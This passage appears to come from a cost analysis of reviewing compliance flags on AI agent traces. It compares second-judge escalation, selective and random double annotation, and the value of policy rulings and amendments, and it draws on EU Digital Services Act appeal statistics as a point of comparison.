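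In the monthly example, escalation would save between $7,000 and $17,000 of the judge's $29,000 bill, which is small compared with the cost of human review. A company could save much more by paying for a better second verdict on each flag. Even at $1.80, a second verdict pays for itself if it correctly clears one flag in 13, since each flag costs $23.73 to review. The second judge may also clear real violations, so people should still read a random sample of the flags it removes.

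### A second reviewer only where needed

Most of the annotation projects above did not have two people read everything. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a study of failures in multi-agent systems, three annotators divided up the traces and marked any label they were unsure of. They then reviewed the uncertain traces together until all three agreed. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, annotators marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain.

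If second reviewers read only that share of the 50,000 flagged cases, the reviews before adjudication would cost $383,000 to $433,000 instead of $667,000. Adjudication would also cost less, but partly because some disagreements would go undiscovered. A reviewer who confidently misreads a clause won't ask for a second opinion. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a similar problem with models, where checking mainly low-confidence outputs can under-represent errors among the confident ones.

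In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, a second annotator instead labelled a random 30% of traces from three agents, balanced by task type, and a third settled disagreements. This costs about the same as rereading the most doubtful 30%. The random sample gives a fair measure of how often reviewers disagree, but it leads to fewer corrections because many of the second readings go to easy cases. A company could split the budget, with second readings for the most doubtful 20% of cases and a random 10% of the others.

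### When a ruling is worth its price

Suppose reviewers can't tell whether the policy allows an agent to issue a $50 delay certificate when the booking stays the same. Let q be the chance that the policy's owner would call this a violation, M the harm of marking a violation as compliant, and F the harm of marking a compliant case as a violation.

Without a ruling, the company can pass every such case, at an average cost of qM, or mark every one as a violation, at an average cost of (1 − q)F. It will prefer the cheaper option. A ruling that costs R and settles n future cases is therefore worth its price if:

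n × min(qM, (1 − q)F) > R

Suppose q is 0.4, M is $50 and F is $20, perhaps for the staff time spent on an unnecessary correction. Passing every case then costs an average of $20 per case, and marking every case as a violation costs $12. A ruling saves the $12 per case that the cheaper option would cost, so a $40 ruling pays for itself if it settles at least four future cases, and a $500 ruling does so if it settles at least 42.

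A ruling is worth most when both mistakes are expensive. Raising M alone to $5,000 wouldn't make the ruling more valuable, because the company could still mark every case as a violation for $12 each. The ruling would still need four cases to recover its cost. If F were also raised to $1,000, perhaps because a false alarm would lead the company to withdraw a service that customers depend on, a ruling would be worth up to $600 for a single future case.

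If the company would otherwise adjudicate every contested case separately, a $40 ruling saves another $40 each time the company reuses it. Im's annotators applied one new rule, on customers who confirm a change and then leave, to seven episodes. At $40 per ruling, reusing the first ruling for the other six episodes would have saved $240.

Amending the policy can save more, because it may prevent the disagreement. If one clause causes 10% of the 13,000 disputes in the monthly example, it costs $52,000 a month in rulings. An amendment that costs $5,000 to draft, approve and test would pay for itself in three days if it ended those disputes, or in six if it ended half of them. The company should then check that the new wording hasn't caused new disputes or permitted something the old rule forbade.

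### Content-moderation appeals

Social media provides much larger numbers on what happens when people review decisions made under written rules. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users contest a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave up something they reported. Most moderation decisions resemble compliance labels in that they enforce the platform's own terms rather than the law. Stieffatre, reporting European Commission figures for Agence Europe, puts the share at 99% for the first half of 2025.

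*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal appeals in the Act's first two years. Platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Kieran Maynard's analysis of platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 gives a higher rate, 39.1% of decided complaints, but Google Search disclosed no outcomes for its 17.8 million complaints.

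Users can also take a platform's decision to an independent dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions made in the year to March 2026, which took 65 days on average. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases where it could review the content. In the other 72% of cases, the platform sent no content and the user won by default. Counting those defaults would raise the overturn rate to 88%, even though the centre had not reviewed the content. A company that records incomplete agent traces as violations would inflate its violation rate in the same way.

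These bodies' fees provide a check on the $40 assumed above. ADR Center's *Service Fees* lists €500 for a basic case needing up to two hours of professional work, and up to €1,500 for a complex one. ADR Center says its fees are designed not to exceed its costs. Appeals Centre Europe planned to charge platforms €100 per dispute at launch, according to The European Correspondent's *You can now challenge content moderation on social media*. The 13,000 rulings in the monthly example would cost €6.5 million at €500 each, or €1.3 million at €100 each. An internal ruling should be cheaper because the company already has the evidence and knows the policy, but half an hour from each of two people is a low estimate for a hard case.

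ADR Center halves its basic fee if the platform reverses its decision or settles before the ruling. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights, another dispute body, ended early in this way. The share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. The writers have an interest in the system's success because they work for User Rights and for a company that sells moderation software. A company could try to settle its own disputes early by showing each reviewer the other's reasons before paying for a ruling. If that settled 35.8% of the 13,000 disputes, it would save about $186,000 a month, less the cost of the reviewers' extra time.

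The reversal rates are a poor guide to how often agents' labels are wrong, because people contest decisions they think are mistaken and some groups submit cases in bulk. Three campaigning organisations supplied more than 1,000 of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed, and it overturned the platform's decision in 68% of those. A reversal also shows only that a second decision-maker disagreed with the first. Someone would have to give the same cases to two dispute bodies to learn how often the bodies are inconsistent.

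Moderators usually judge a post or an account, while a compliance reviewer may have to follow dozens of messages and tool calls. Anyone who sees a hateful post can report it and appeal if the platform leaves it up, but customers have little reason to report refunds they shouldn't have received.
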